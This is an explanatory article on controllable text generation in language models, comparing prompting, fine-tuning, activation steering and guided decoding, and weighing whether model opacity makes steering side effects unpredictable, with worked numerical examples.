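# Controllable text generation: why its effects on language models are hard to predict, and what interpretable intervention points would change

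## How generated text is controlled, and what each method changes

Controllable text generation means making a language model produce text that meets a stated condition, such as a topic, a tone, a word limit or the absence of insults. In *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) define the task as meeting the condition while keeping the text fluent, helpful and varied. Hard control involves conditions that are easy to check, such as a required keyword or a maximum length, while soft control concerns qualities such as sentiment or style, which a person or another model has to judge.

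People can impose a condition at several places in a model, and they understand some of those places far better than others. People disagree about whether this difference affects how predictable the results are. To follow the disagreement, readers need a basic idea of what a model computes between receiving a question and giving an answer.

### From a prefix to the next token

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, called the prefix, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

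Most current models compute these probabilities with a transformer, a network made of a stack of layers. The model first looks up each token of the prefix in a table and gets a list of numbers for it, often thousands of numbers long. Each layer then makes two additions to the list at every position in the text. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

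h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention term + feed-forward term.

Researchers call the running total h at a given token and layer the hidden state, an activation, or the state of the residual stream. Because every layer adds to this shared total, a vector added at a middle layer reaches all later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it.

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one set of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

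Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words. After the prefix "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program running the model then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "all", and tends to produce dull, repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "the" would come up about one time in three. The temperature setting divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and lowers the probability of "that" to 0.02.

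The chosen token then joins the prefix, and the whole computation runs again for the next token. A small change in one step can therefore change everything after it. For example, an answer that opens with "Yes" continues differently from one that opens with "It depends".

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) of each token given those before it. Liang and colleagues express control by adding a condition C to every factor, which makes it p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎, C). The formula doesn't specify how C enters the computation, and control methods differ in how they do this. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, sort the methods by what they modify. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), and steering changes the activations. A fourth family, guided decoding, acts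 on the token probabilities at the end of the computation.

### Asking, and retraining

Suppose someone runs a question-answering service and wants more concise answers. The rating guide in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human judgements of model answers, measures length against what the question requires, so of two answers with the same length, one can be concise and the other verbose. For a yes-or-no question, a bare "yes" is succinct, while "yes" followed by a restatement of the question and an explanation is verbose.

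The easiest way to control generated text is to put an instruction in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin give a sample system prompt, the text an operator places before the user's input, that includes "Answer concisely and correctly." Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 127 papers on conversational agents for *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* and found that "concise" was among the four most common style words in prompts. Such an instruction lengthens the prefix and, through attention, changes the hidden states at later positions, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

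The writer of a prompt knows what its wording would mean to a human assistant, but not how the model will respond. If the prompt asks for concise answers, the writer has to read them to find out how much shorter they get and what the model leaves out. The writer can ask for "very concise" or "extremely concise" answers, but as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, prompting has no explicit mechanism for adjusting strength continuously. A variant called the soft prompt replaces the words of an instruction with vectors produced by training, and so loses the advantage of being readable.

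Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the wanted behaviour. For the question-answering service, these might be a few thousand questions, each with a concise answer. For each token of each answer, the training procedure computes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity on average. The new weights are Θ + ΔΘ, where Θ is the original weights and ΔΘ is whatever change the procedure arrives at. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts ΔΘ to the product of two small matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to train. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses preferences instead of example answers. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards outputs that the second model scores highly.

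Here the user knows the examples and the training objective. The user could also print out ΔΘ, but would learn little from it. Many different changes would fit the same examples, and the user finds out which one training produced by looking at what the model writes afterwards. Liang and colleagues give an example from sentiment control. If the positive texts in the training data are mostly about science and the negative ones mostly about finance, the model may tie the instruction "positive" to science. Similarly, if most of the concise answers in a training set deal with simple questions and contain no warnings, the model may tie conciseness to those features.

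Fine-tuning is also hard to undo, at least when it changes all the weights and nobody has kept the old ones. Ostermann and colleagues list reversibility as one advantage of methods that leave the weights unchanged, including steering.

### Adding a vector to the hidden states

Activation steering adds a chosen list of numbers to the hidden state while the model generates:

h′ = h + a·v

Here h is the hidden state at some layer and token, v is the steering vector, and a is the steering strength. A larger positive a moves h further in the direction of v, a negative a moves it in the opposite direction, and a = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

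The vector usually comes from examples. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) calls the difference of means a widely used way to estimate it, and the recipe is short. For concision, one would start with a list of questions and write two answers to each, one concise and one wordy. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, build pairs of this sort for many behaviours, and keep the two answers as close in wording as they can so that little besides the wanted quality differs. The next step is to run every question and answer through the model and record the hidden state at one layer and one fixed token position. Then one averages the states from the concise answers, averages those from the wordy answers, and subtracts. In the notation of *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*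 (2025),

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean over examples that show the behaviour and μ⁻ the mean over examples that do not.

As an invented example, suppose a model's hidden states have only three entries, and they average (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) for concise answers and (1.0, −1.0, 1.5) for wordy ones. Subtracting the wordy average from the concise one gives v = (1.0, 0, −1.0). If the hidden state partway through a new answer is (0.4, 0.3, 0.8), steering with strength 0.5 adds 0.5v to it, and the remaining layers continue from the result, (0.9, 0.3, 0.3).

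Subtraction removes what both sets of answers share, including the topics of the questions, and leaves every systematic difference between them. If the concise answers are also blunter or offer fewer examples, v will contain some of that as well as the difference in wordiness. The method also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction among its hidden states, so that moving along the direction gives more of the concept. Ostermann and colleagues consider it enough for practical use if the hypothesis holds approximately and often.

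Several choices remain after the subtraction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the experimenters scaled the vector to length one and added it at every token position at layer 40, halfway through the network. They used greedy decoding so that chance played no part in the differences between outputs, and ran the model with a = 0 as a control. Another group might have picked a different layer or taken the averages elsewhere. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) studies only the last of these choices, which hidden states to use to compute v. The vector can also be trained directly or taken from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites hidden states as a small number of active features.

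People choose most of these settings by trial. Cho and colleagues tried their vectors at several layers and kept, for each style, the layer whose outputs a judging model most often chose over unsteered ones. Xu and colleagues searched for the best strength on a set of validation questions. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, raised the strength only as far as the text stayed sound. One of their tests was that the original model should predict the steered text at most 20% worse than its own.

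The user of a steering vector can inspect every entry of the vector, its strength, the layer where it is applied and the examples used to make it. They don't know what the entries represent or how later layers will use them. The user of a prompt can read the instruction but can't directly see the activations it will change.

The difference between steering a model and changing its weights is smaller than it sounds. Cho and colleagues stored each of their steering vectors in the model as a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output every time it runs. The result is the same as adding the vector separately, but the vector is now part of the model's weights.

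### Adjusting the next-token probabilities

Guided decoding changes the logits after the model has computed them, or changes the resulting probabilities, before the program picks a token. In the four-word example, adding 1 to the logit of "the" raises its probability from 0.33 to 0.57. The probability of "all" falls from 0.44 to 0.28, and the three words whose logits didn't change keep their proportions to one another. In general, adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by e^b.

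One way to get concise answers is to raise the logit of the token that ends an answer, which tends to make answers stop sooner. A quality like politeness doesn't correspond to a single token, so most methods in this family use a classifier or a second language model to judge possible continuations.

Of the four families, this one gives the user the most control over the next token. The user can read the new probabilities before a token is chosen and knows which word each one belongs to. The user has less control over later steps, because the chosen token joins the prefix and the model computes everything again. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the unaltered model would have written "Yes, unless you have kidney disease." A bonus for stopping may cut the answer off after "Yes". The user set the exact size of the bonus, but it applied whether or not the answer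 was safe to end there.

### What the user wanted, and what else changed

The target effect of an intervention is the change in behaviour that the user wants, in this case concise answers. A side effect is any other change in behaviour it causes. The lost warning about kidney disease is a side effect, and so would be answers that sound less expert or a model that refuses more requests. Grammar can also suffer. Liang and colleagues give the example "Tomatoes need sun water good grow", which stays on topic but is ungrammatical.

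Measuring a method's intended effect or its side effects requires comparing the altered model with the original. Yang and colleagues run both models on the same prompts and subtract one's scores from the other's. They score the wanted behaviour separately from language quality, general abilities such as mathematics, and safety. They record side effects as degradation, so an improvement has a negative value.

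Where the target effect stops and a side effect begins is partly a matter of judgement. A concise answer must leave something out, so a user who asks for concision should expect less detail. Cho and colleagues concede that "unintended" is subjective, and reserve "side effect" for changes that are also unexpected. A loss of apparent expertise counts, since an expert can be brief. The broader definition does not depend on what anyone expected, but it includes harmless changes along with harmful ones, and somebody still has to decide which matter.

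Users know which target effect to test for because they have already named it, but they have no such list of side effects. Many side effects can also appear only on prompts that allow them. Questions about capital cities, for example, won't show whether a steered model has become more willing to help with a break-in. Ong and colleagues therefore score every steered output on 67 behaviours, using six sets of prompts that range from coding problems to borderline-harmful requests. They say the usual practice is to apply the steering first and then check a few hand-picked measures.

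## The argument that opacity makes interventions unpredictable

The introduction to *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) argues that people usually can't work out the side effects of changing a model in advance, because they don't know what the numbers they are changing mean. On this view, a model with parts people could interpret would be easier to control. The introduction illustrates the argument with an example about gender bias.

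Given the prefix "The CEO believes that", a model may favour "he" over "she" as the next word. The word "CEO" seems to cause this, since replacing it with "nurse" reverses the preference. Removing the bias requires a change that works wherever "CEO" appears. Ideally, a single change to how the model represents the word would have a known effect in every context. Hewitt and colleagues write that almost any intervention in a transformer has "complex, non-linear effects that depend on context". Although the model's token table holds one fixed list of numbers for "CEO", that list affects the output only through the later layers.

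Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. People choose a change to an opaque model by its results on the cases they test, and not because they know what the changed quantity means.
2. The path from that quantity to the text is non-linear and depends on the context.
3. Results in the tested contexts therefore don't settle what will happen in untested ones.
4. If a part of the model made a fixed contribution to the output that people could read, they could work out the effect of changing it beforehand.

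The conclusion is that people could control a model built from such parts more reliably.

### Choosing a change by its results

The procedure that Yang and colleagues use to set steering strength fits the description in the first premise. They try each method at a range of strengths, and a judging model gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the wanted concept (C), for addressing the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

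3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or zero if any of them is zero. An answer with 2 points for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency scores 1.5. They keep the strength with the highest average, and concede that choosing it on the evaluation prompts may make the results look somewhat too good. At no stage does anyone need a view on what the vector represents.

A good score doesn't reveal the meaning either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show that many different vectors can have the same effect. For a small change, the logits move by approximately

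a·J·v

where v is the steering vector, a is its strength and J is a matrix that records how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the hidden state. Suppose that multiplying J by some other vector v₀ gives zero. Then v and v + v₀ move the logits by the same amount, and nobody can tell them apart by looking at the output. Large models, they argue, usually have many such v₀.

They tested this on two models and five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector left the trait scores almost unchanged, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods, the difference of means and the main direction in which the activations vary. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the steered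 texts had similar scores. This comparison is less convincing, because two vectors with little effect would also produce similar texts.

The algebra supports the premise without it, but the practical consequence is less clear. J differs from prefix to prefix, so a v₀ that has no effect on the tested prompts could have one on others. But Venkatesh and Kurapath found that the equivalence held across varied sets of prompts. If two vectors behave alike everywhere, a user who only wants control has no reason to care which one the model actually uses.

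### From tested prompts to untested ones

In a transformer, the Jacobian J of the logits with respect to the hidden state changes with the prefix, so the effect of adding a vector v to the hidden state after one prefix may not carry over to another. If the logits were a linear function of the hidden state, adding v would change them by the same amount after every prefix, and a few tests would be enough to predict its effect.

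*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses what researchers can conclude from such tests. Suppose that changing a model's activations makes it refuse harmful requests. The researcher has learned that the change works under the tested conditions, but not that they have found the model's own mechanism for refusing, or that the change will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round the model's safety training). A steering vector may mix several concepts, or exploit a shortcut that exists only in the tested prompts.

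They illustrate this with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look, weigh and feel the same, and a person needs a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, two explanations of why a vector works can both fit the results from every prompt tried so far but predict different results for a new one.

Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English prompts and kept it fixed for prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The target concept often appeared as it had in English, but the answers tended to become less relevant and less fluent. The English tests therefore predicted the target effect fairly well but the side effects less well.

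Joshi and colleagues describe an opposing view, which they call pragmatic and attribute to Neel Nanda and others. It recommends choosing test tasks on which success would mean real progress, and judging methods by their results on those tasks, whether or not they reveal how the model works. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which a method would pass the test but fail at the real goal. This is a fair reply, but understanding the model isn't the only way to rule out such explanations. More varied and more adversarial tests can also rule out some of them. As with nearly everything people test, no finite set of tests can establish what happens in every other context, but tests can still show that some outcomes are much more likely than others.

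### What a readable part would add

Hewitt and colleagues propose the Backpack, a model that stores several fixed vectors for each word, and people can read in advance what each vector contributes to the logits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one vector for "CEO" adds 0.8 to the logit of "he" and subtracts 0.2 from the logit of "she", and that the model multiplies both by a weight it computes from the context. The vector then raises the logit of "he" relative to that of "she" by 1.0 times the weight, and halving the vector removes 0.5 times the weight. This lowers the odds of "he" against "she" by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, when the weight is 1, but by a factor of only about 1.05 when the weight is 0.1.

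The weight is never negative, so the direction of the effect is the same in every context. The size of the effect is known once the model has computed the weight for a particular prefix. This is an improvement over a transformer, but it falls a little short of the ideal in the CEO example, because someone who edits the vector doesn't know in advance how much the edit will affect a new sentence.

Hewitt and colleagues caution that no architecture is inherently interpretable, and that the usefulness of the Backpack's guarantee depends on how well its vectors specialise for the kind of control someone wants.

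*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) makes a related argument, but it concerns how far an intervention's effects spread, not whether anyone can predict them, as the opacity argument does. It argues that because a model's features overlap, changing one disturbs the others, which prevents isolated interventions. Fine-tuning a model to reduce this interference let the experimenters swap a single concept without affecting others.

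### What counts as a prediction

Testing the argument requires a definition of a correct prediction. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give one in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, where they present Steerling-8B, a model that passes its output through labelled concepts. They call the condition agreement:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Δℓ is the observed change in a token's logit, found by running the model with and without the intervention and subtracting. Δ̂ℓ is the predicted change, which must be calculated from the contributions assigned to the parts, without running the altered model. ξ is the tolerance. If someone predicts that an edit will lower the logit of "he" by 0.50 and it falls by 0.46, the error is 0.04, which meets the condition at a tolerance of 0.05 but not at 0.01. When a model's final step only adds contributions together, the tolerance for changing one of them can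 be zero.

A further condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for states like the altered one. For a labelled concept, this means keeping its value within the range observed in the model or sampled during training. Agreement alone doesn't ensure validity. Where contributions add up, someone could multiply one by a thousand and still predict the logits exactly, but the model would be in a state that never occurred in training and might produce nonsense.

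Agreement also does not establish that the label on a part is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Even if the predicted change in the logits were exactly right, a person relying on the label would be misled about what they had changed. Madsen and colleagues therefore require separately that the description be accurate.

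A more serious problem for the argument is that a prediction can meet the agreement condition even if nobody understands the changed part. In an ordinary transformer, a·J·v approximately predicts the change in the logits from the unaltered run alone. Venkatesh and Kurapath note that the error grows with the square of the steering strength, so it is small when the steering is gentle. But J has to be recomputed for every prefix, so an opaque model allows limited predictions without providing a simple rule that someone could read once and apply across contexts.

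### Large, unwanted and inconsistent effects

An alarming effect can still be predictable. For example, setting a token's logit to minus infinity, the largest possible reduction, always makes the token's probability zero.

Unwanted effects can also be regular. Yang and colleagues found that side effects generally grow with the target effect as steering gets stronger. A user may dislike trading fluency for a stronger style, but can plan for it.

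Inconsistent effects can still be predictable. Ong and colleagues found that steering the model Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Although this asymmetry may be unexpected, both effects held up on retesting, so anyone with these results could expect them again under similar conditions. Steering's failures on some behaviours also follow a pattern. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when the differences between the paired training examples point in similar directions, which a user can check before steering.

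The argument depends on whether people could have predicted an intervention's effect beforehand. A finding that steering harms fluency, or that it works for politeness but not for honesty, therefore doesn't support the argument by itself.

### Deducing an effect and forecasting it

People can predict an effect by deducing it from how a thing works or by forecasting it statistically from what happened in similar cases. Interpretable parts are supposed to make deduction possible, but medicine has made a lot of progress with statistical forecasting.

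Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for more than half a century, but knowledge of how it works is still limited, according to *Retrospective analysis of lithium treatment*. Doctors found the safe range by trying different doses. In *Lithium*, Strawbridge, Boules and colleagues (2025) trace that range to a 1954 study in which researchers kept raising the dose after patients' mania had resolved, until diarrhoea, nausea or tremor appeared. When they then lowered the dose, the toxic symptoms receded and the benefit remained. Doctors now commonly aim for 0.6 to 0.8 millimoles per litre of blood serum, and toxicity occurs mostly above 1.5.

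Deduction helps with one step of the treatment, finding the dose that will produce a given blood level. In *A one-compartment model provides benchmark Lithium dose prediction*, Kavanagh, Asprey and colleagues (2025) calculated the dose from a patient's age, sex, height and weight. They assumed that lithium spreads through the body's water, that the body absorbs 90% of a dose, and that half of the lithium leaves every 24 hours. In 54 patients, after they had excluded five outliers, the average error was 10 mg with a standard deviation of 148 mg, which is less than the smallest whole tablet in Britain (200 mg). Older formulas based on linear regression did worse because, Kavanagh and colleagues explain, such formulas stay accurate only for patients like those who supplied their data.

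This is much the same advantage that Hewitt and colleagues want from readable parts. But the calculation is only partly deductive, since it estimates body water with equations that other researchers fitted statistically. It also predicts only the blood level. Doctors know from experience with other patients what that level will do for a patient's mood.

Lithium is also safe only under supervision. Strawbridge and colleagues list dehydration, infections and other medicines among the factors that can contribute to lithium poisoning, so patients need regular blood tests. A forecast from past cases can be good enough to act on, as long as someone keeps checking whether the present case still resembles them.

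### Two gaps in the argument

It may be possible to forecast what a steering vector will do even if nobody can deduce it. Ong and colleagues tried this using only runs of the unsteered model, and correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease for 68–78% of the side effects their method flagged. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) is another attempt, for steering with sparse autoencoder features. If such forecasts remain accurate on new kinds of prompts, opacity matters much less than the argument implies. But they may work only on prompts like the ones used to develop them, which is the same weakness that the regression formulas for lithium have.

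Agreement also concerns only a logit at a single step, not the whole text. Making "he" and "she" more equally likely after "The CEO believes that" doesn't guarantee an unbiased story, because the model may still describe a female CEO differently from a male one.

A uniform change isn't always a useful correction either. In "Robert is our CEO, and I think that", the name makes "he" a reasonable continuation. An edit that weakens the push towards "he" wherever "CEO" appears will weaken it here too, unless the model gives the edited part of the word no weight. Hewitt and colleagues tested their own correction on prompts with a single profession word, such as "My CEO said that", where "he", "she" and "they" are all acceptable. They describe this setting as limited, and it doesn't cover longer texts about a named executive.

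## Why adding the same vector has different effects in different contexts

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers, but its effect on the text varies from prompt to prompt. Li, Li and Huang (2026) point out in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* that a vector that helps on average can still backfire on a sizeable share of inputs. According to the second premise of the opacity argument, this happens because the path from the hidden state to the text is non-linear and depends on the context. Several mechanisms act along that path, and the effects of some are much easier to calculate than those of others.

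### Non-linear layers

A transformer's feed-forward networks contain thousands of small units that respond to their input in a non-linear way. A common one is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose that two such units together compute

f(h) = ReLU(h) − 2·ReLU(h − 1)

where h is a single number that depends on the prefix. The output is 0 as long as h is negative, climbs to 1 as h goes from 0 to 1, and then falls. Adding 1 to h has three different results, depending on where h starts:

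| Starting h | Output before | Output after adding 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Someone who tested the push only on prompts where h starts near 0 would conclude that it raises the output. They could have calculated all three results from the formula and the starting value. But a language model passes the hidden state through dozens of layers, each with thousands of units and an attention step, so calculating the result for a new prompt is much the same as running the model.

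In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) estimated how sharply real models respond to changes in a steering vector. For each wanted behaviour, they picked a token that signals it, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and used the negative logarithm of its probability as a loss. They estimated the second derivatives of this loss with respect to the vector, which describe how fast the slope changes along each direction. Across 36 combinations of model, task and layer, the loss curved between 50 and 3,727 times as much along the most curved direction they found as along the least curved.

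Next they removed from each steering vector its components along the 15 most curved directions. These made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector pointed in almost the same direction as the original (cosine above 0.97). On a Llama model, however, a component with 2.6% of the squared length accounted for nearly all of the difference between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities. Despite being so similar to the originals, the cleaned vectors did better in all 25 comparisons of generated text. On one layer of a Mistral model, for example, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97.

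Azizi and colleagues attribute this to later layers amplifying the curved directions strongly, and differently for each input. Their results fit that explanation, but they averaged the curvature over 12 prompts and did not measure how it varies between them. They also report that steering along the curved component alone gave the wrong result on 53–100% of inputs. This is not clearly worse than steering with random vectors, which gave the wrong result on 60–86% of inputs in most conditions.

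### Overlapping concepts

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a direction, and the dot product of the hidden state with that direction measures how strongly the model represents the concept. The dot product is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. In a plane, for example, two directions can be perpendicular, but a third must overlap with at least one of them.

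The superposition hypothesis holds that language models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. These overlaps can be small because hidden states have many dimensions. Those of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the hypothesis that concepts lie along nearly perpendicular directions. But the directions of concepts aren't random, and related concepts may lie much closer together.

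Suppose the formality and politeness directions each have length one, and the cosine between them is 0.3. Adding a vector of length 5 along the formality direction raises the politeness reading by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. This side effect is the same for every starting state, so anyone who knows the two directions can calculate it before steering. In the ReLU example, calculating the effect of the added vector also requires knowing h.

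Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, write the change in the reading of any concept as

f · (x − h)

where f is the concept's direction, h the original hidden state and x the steered one. They define collateral damage as the average square of this change over all concepts other than the target. Since nobody has a complete list of concept directions, they estimate it from the hidden states that a model produces on ordinary text, and count a movement as more damaging if it runs along directions in which those states are usually large.

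On Qwen2.5-14B, the estimate had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. But the comparison includes pushes of many strengths, and a stronger push both raises the estimate and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of the push's size would probably correlate strongly with accuracy. The estimate is also a single total, so it doesn't show whether the model has become ruder or worse at arithmetic.

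Knowing the exact reading for every concept wouldn't be enough to predict what the model writes. If later layers make an answer more polite only when the politeness reading exceeds 2, raising the reading by 1.5 will have that effect if it starts at 1 but not if it starts at 0. The overlap is easy to calculate, but its effect on the text depends on the non-linear layers that follow.

### What the examples leave in the vector

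A steering vector estimated from examples rarely represents exactly one concept, because it keeps every systematic difference between the two sets of examples. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared wording, answer format and task framing among the usual differences. *Steering by Influence* (2026) estimates directions from gradients instead of hidden states and has the same problem. It uses a pair of sentences in which someone looks out of the window and sees an elegant tall "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". A direction estimated from this pair alone would include the difference between striding and soaring as well as the difference between a giraffe and a cloud.

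Averaging over many pairs reduces accidental differences. If these are independent from pair to pair, their effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so 100 pairs leave a tenth as much as one. Averaging doesn't reduce a difference that recurs in every pair.

Large example sets can also contain less variety than their size suggests. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model writes pairs of contrasting prompts and each pair is applied to the same list of questions. Five pairs and 20 questions would give 100 differences, but a quirk in one pair's wording would appear in 20 of them. Early steering vectors often came from multiple-choice questions with the answers already filled in, which limited how well they carried over to free writing.

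These leftovers matter more in some contexts than in others. Suppose most of the concise answers in an example set are bulleted lists. The resulting vector will push towards lists as well as brevity. This extra push may be enough to produce a list when the question is about the ingredients of a soup, where a list is already a plausible answer, but it may have no visible effect on a yes-or-no question.

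Averaging also assumes that there is one direction to find. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curveball Steering*, using examples about corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) in a small Llama model. They sorted the hidden states of examples without the behaviour into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors differed substantially from the overall one. The usual difference of means would then be a compromise that suits none of the clusters especially well.

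### Strong pushes

During training, a model's later layers receive only hidden states that the earlier layers have produced from text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered hidden state almost surely matches no state that any prompt could produce. The proof uses the fact that prompts, as sequences of tokens, are countable, while the possible hidden states form a continuous space. The states that prompts can produce are isolated points in that space, so adding a vector would have to lead from one such point exactly to another to give a matching state.

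The theorem concerns exact matches, not distances, so it applies equally to tiny and large pushes and can't be used to work out when a push is too large. *Why Steering Works* (2026) makes the plausible modelling assumption that ordinary hidden states lie on or near a curved surface, and that later layers decode a state less reliably the further steering moves it from that surface.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the effects of steering strength in a much simplified model. The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, with no layers in between. They define a concept as a set of tokens, and assume that every context contains tokens from only one concept and that the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. They concede that real contexts can contain more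 than one concept and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to neat sets of tokens.

In this model the logits change in a straight line as the strength a increases. Steering multiplies each token's probability by

e^(a·M)

and the softmax then rescales the results. M is the average log-probability of the token in the examples with the concept minus its average in the examples without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone steers towards joy and that M is 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for "fine". A strength of 2.25 then has these effects after two different prefixes:

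| | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "fine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix A, unsteered | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Prefix A, steered | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Prefix B, unsteered | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Prefix B, steered | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

Adding the same vector more than triples the probability of "happy" after prefix A but lowers it after prefix B. This example has no non-linear layers, so the difference comes from the softmax alone. As the added vector grows, "happy" first gains probability from "fine" and then loses it to "ecstatic". The loss starts sooner after prefix B, where "ecstatic" was already more likely.

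Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall in this way, and that the strength at which a token peaks depends on the context. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than tokens inside it. The probability of the target concept as a whole keeps rising along an S-shaped curve.

They also derive that cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, increases with the square of the strength when the strength is small, so doubling a weak push makes the increase about four times as large. For an actual transformer, they prove that as a·v becomes very large, the logits approach those that the steering vector would produce by itself, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. This happens because the model rescales its hidden state before computing the logits, which leaves almost nothing of the original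 state.

Tests on 11 language models and 12 concepts mostly supported this. For each strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and used another model to judge whether the concept was present. The share of continuations containing the concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, though sometimes punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. When steering towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

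The effect is therefore easy to predict when the added vector is very small or very large. A tiny vector changes almost nothing, and an enormous one makes the model produce much the same words after any prompt. Context matters most at intermediate sizes, where steering is also useful.

### Feedback from the text

The effects described so far occur within a single step, but steering usually continues for a whole answer. Once steering changes a token, later hidden states differ because of the new text as well as the vector. If steering had a 2% chance of changing the chosen token at each step, the text would have a 64% chance of departing from the unsteered version within 50 tokens.

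Azizi and colleagues tracked the difference between steered and unsteered next-token probabilities over the length of an answer. At one layer of the Mistral model, the difference grew by a factor of 3.8 over 100 tokens, and by a factor of 2.5 after they removed the most curved components of the vector. On the Qwen model, it roughly doubled.

This growth doesn't necessarily make the steering more effective. Li and colleagues argue that as the answer moves the hidden state into new regions, a fixed vector points less and less in the direction that would strengthen the concept there, which would explain why control often fades in long texts. Feedback can presumably also help the steering, because a cheerful opening makes a cheerful continuation more likely, whether or not the vector is still pushing that way.

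### How much a straight line explains

There is a fair case that models are often close to linear in practice, in which case none of this would matter much. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites earlier work that found linear directions for truthfulness, refusal and sentiment, among others. Subtracting one average activation from another also often yields a vector that makes a model more cheerful, which would be surprising if such directions didn't exist at least approximately.

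A small push changes the logits by approximately a·J·v, so its effect is roughly proportional to its strength. The ReLU example is exactly linear between 0 and 1, where adding 0.1 or 0.2 raises the output by the same amount.

But an effect can be proportional to the size of the push and still differ between contexts. In the example, adding 0.1 raises the output by 0.1 from h = 0.5 but lowers it by 0.1 from h = 1.5. Both responses are perfectly linear, but they have opposite signs. Keeping the push small deals with the problem of strength, but for the effect to be similar across contexts, the slopes would also have to be similar from one prompt to the next. We can't tell whether they are from a smooth curve averaged over 12 prompts, like those of Taimeskhanov and colleagues.

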